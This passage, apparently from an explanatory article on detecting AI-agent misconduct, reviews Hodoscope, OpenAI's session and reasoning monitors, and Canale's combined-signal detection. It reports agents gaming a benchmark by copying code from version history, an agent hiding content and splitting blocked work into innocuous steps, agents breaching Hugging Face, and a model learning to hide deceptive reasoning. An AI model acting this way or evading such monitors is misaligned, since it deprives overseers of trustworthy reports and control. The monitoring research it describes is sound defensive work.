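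4. A person inspects the actions that are most distinctive of one group.

At a point *p* on the map, the score for group *g* is

Δ*g*(*p*) = *fg*(*p*) − (1/(*K* − 1)) Σ *fh*(*p*)

where *K* is the number of groups, *fg* is the density of group *g*'s actions, and the sum runs over every other group *h*. A common action such as opening a file scores near zero if all the groups do it equally often.

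The tool exposed a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark that asks agents to rewrite missing parts of software projects. One model stood out for searching the projects' version history, which still contained the original code, and copying that code. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 per cent.

Across three collections of traces, a reviewer who followed the tool's ranking would have reached the first confirmed case of misconduct within about four actions on average, compared with between 6 and 91 actions under random selection. In a similar case on another benchmark, Zhong and colleagues used a language model as a judge. The model classified a search of the version history as routine and identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit.

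Hodoscope still relies on how often actions occur, but it describes each action by its purpose and compares an agent with other agents instead of with its own past. This comparison could help if one of several models has been misaligned from the start. It helps little if all of them misbehave equally often, because no group stands out. Misconduct in a single run may also be too rare to form a visible cluster. People have to judge the differences the tool finds, since many are harmless. None of the tests involved an agent that was trying to blend in.

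### Reading the agent's work and reasoning

A monitor that reads content can assess the e-mail, code or recommendation itself. In March, OpenAI described one it uses on its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking and reviews each session within 30 minutes of it ending. It reads the whole conversation, including tool calls, their results and the agent's reasoning. It then gives suspicious cases a category and severity and passes them to people.

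Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own tests, and no real session reached the highest severity level. People can investigate 1,000 alerts, but the tool-count detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested would raise nearly two million false alerts in ten million sessions.

A low number of alerts could also mean the monitor missed many incidents. It flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, but employees tend to report what is easy to notice. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on real work.

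In one case that IT Brief UK describes, an agent that was denied access obscured suspicious content and split the work into steps that each looked harmless, then switched to a permitted approach. It was hiding its actions from a check on individual steps, which is different from matching a statistical baseline. A monitor that reads the whole session is more likely to detect where such steps lead.

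Monitoring an agent's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). OpenAI had monitors that read reasoning before the Hugging Face incident but didn't run them on the evaluations involved. It later estimated that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for such behaviour.

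An alert also has to reach someone who acts on it. An OpenAI team saw some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant it was. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors for all tool-using training and evaluation of its more capable models. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

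A review after the session comes too late to prevent harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows a long run as it unfolds and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. However, these were known failures, and the safeguards had been built in response to such failures. OpenAI also offers customers a monitor that runs alongside the agent without delaying its actions. OpenAI warns in *Misalignment monitoring* that an action may be complete before this monitor flags it, and that a flag isn't proof of misconduct.

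Adding examples of cheating to a monitor's instructions can make it more or less accurate. Zhong and colleagues gave several monitors six examples found with Hodoscope. The area under the curve rose from 0.619 to 0.684 for GPT-4o-mini but fell from 0.967 to 0.926 for GPT-5.4-mini, perhaps because the examples narrowed the stronger model's search.

These monitors also depend on the agent's reasoning staying readable and honest. Kovařík and colleagues noted that penalties for deceptive reasoning had taught one OpenAI model to hide the signs of it. If the monitor and the agent are versions of the same model, they may also share flaws.

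### Combining weak signals

A detector too noisy to use alone may still add useful information to other evidence. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this on a simulated technology company with 200 employees and about 415,000 logged events a day. The attackers were intruders, dishonest employees and compromised services, not AI agents.

Canale's method keeps a risk score *r* for each person, device or service. When a detector fires with a score *s* between 0 and 1, the method first reduces the score according to *f*, the number of times a day that this detector or rule normally fires. It then adds the result to the existing risk:

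*w* = *s* / (1 + *f*/10)

new *r* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

A signal with a score of 0.5 from a rule that fires once a day gets a weight of about 0.45. Two of these raise the risk from zero to 0.70, which is enough for an alert, although one alone would not be. The same score from a rule that fires 1,000 times a day gets a weight of 0.005. The risk halves every six hours, so old signals soon have little effect.

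The table shows the average results over ten simulations. The last column assumes that analysts can deal with ten false alarms a day.

| Method | False alarms a day at its own threshold | Attacks found at that threshold | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events alone | 14,000 | 58% | 4% |
| Baselines of each person's, device's or service's behaviour | 317 | 56% | 7% |
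| Combined signals | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| Combined signals, after tuning the rules | 11 | 63% | 63% |

The combined signals came from rules and behaviour baselines, not from the detector that used only order. But order did add information, because when Canale added that detector to a simpler version of the combination, it found 84 per cent of the attacks that left signs in several parts of the company's systems, up from 72 per cent. Canale set no limit on false alarms for this measurement.

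An imitator has to look normal to every contributing detector, and different kinds of records can raise the total variation limit on detection. But whoever writes the rules also has to anticipate roughly what the attacker will do. The best version of Canale's method also spread risk between connected people and machines. It found 97 per cent of the older types of attack, but 30 per cent of the ten types that Canale added after tuning the rules. On a large set of real login records, Canale's methods found attackers' activity only once within the allowed number of false alarms.

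Canale also gave the combined alerts to language models, which closed about 90 per cent of the false ones. But they closed every alert for 31 to 44 per cent of the attacks that the earlier stage had detected. The models made further mistakes when text the attacker controlled contained innocent-sounding explanations. A misaligned agent would also write much of the text its monitor reads, so the monitor could have the same weakness.

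Limiting the model's authority helped. In the design Canale recommends, fixed rules send the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model can close other alerts only when it is highly confident. In three simulations, 25 detected attacks depended on the judgement of the model, Gemini 4, and it dismissed none of them. In three later simulations, it dismissed four detected attacks.

### Where a regularity score still helps

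A score based on order, frequency or timing still helps where legitimate work varies little, as it did for Dang's customer-service agent. An operator with one narrow workflow has time to ask why a run departed from it. The score can also stop crude hijacks by attackers who haven't studied the usual order of calls.

Such scores can also reveal accidents and reckless behaviour, since an agent that isn't trying to look normal may stand out. On 4 July, sustained activity by OpenAI's agents brought down an internal software service. On 19 July, an alert about unusual identity-related calls led to the investigation that uncovered what the agents were doing. OpenAI doesn't describe how the alert worked, and the alert came about a week after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. An alert about unusual activity can therefore be useful even when it comes too late to prevent the first harm.

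A weak score can also help overseers decide what to read. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used language models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in these conversations as in others. If it broke the rules in 1 per cent of other conversations, it would have followed them in about 98 per cent of the selected ones, so a worsening mood justifies reading a conversation but not concluding that anything went wrong.

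The gain can be larger for agents. If 2 per cent of sessions were attacked, the network that Abbasi and colleagues trained on tool order would flag a set of sessions containing about 12 times as many attacks as a random sample of the same size. But an overseer who read only flagged sessions would miss any attack altered to evade the network. An agent can't lower its chance of being randomly sampled by looking normal, but random sampling takes much longer to find rare misconduct.
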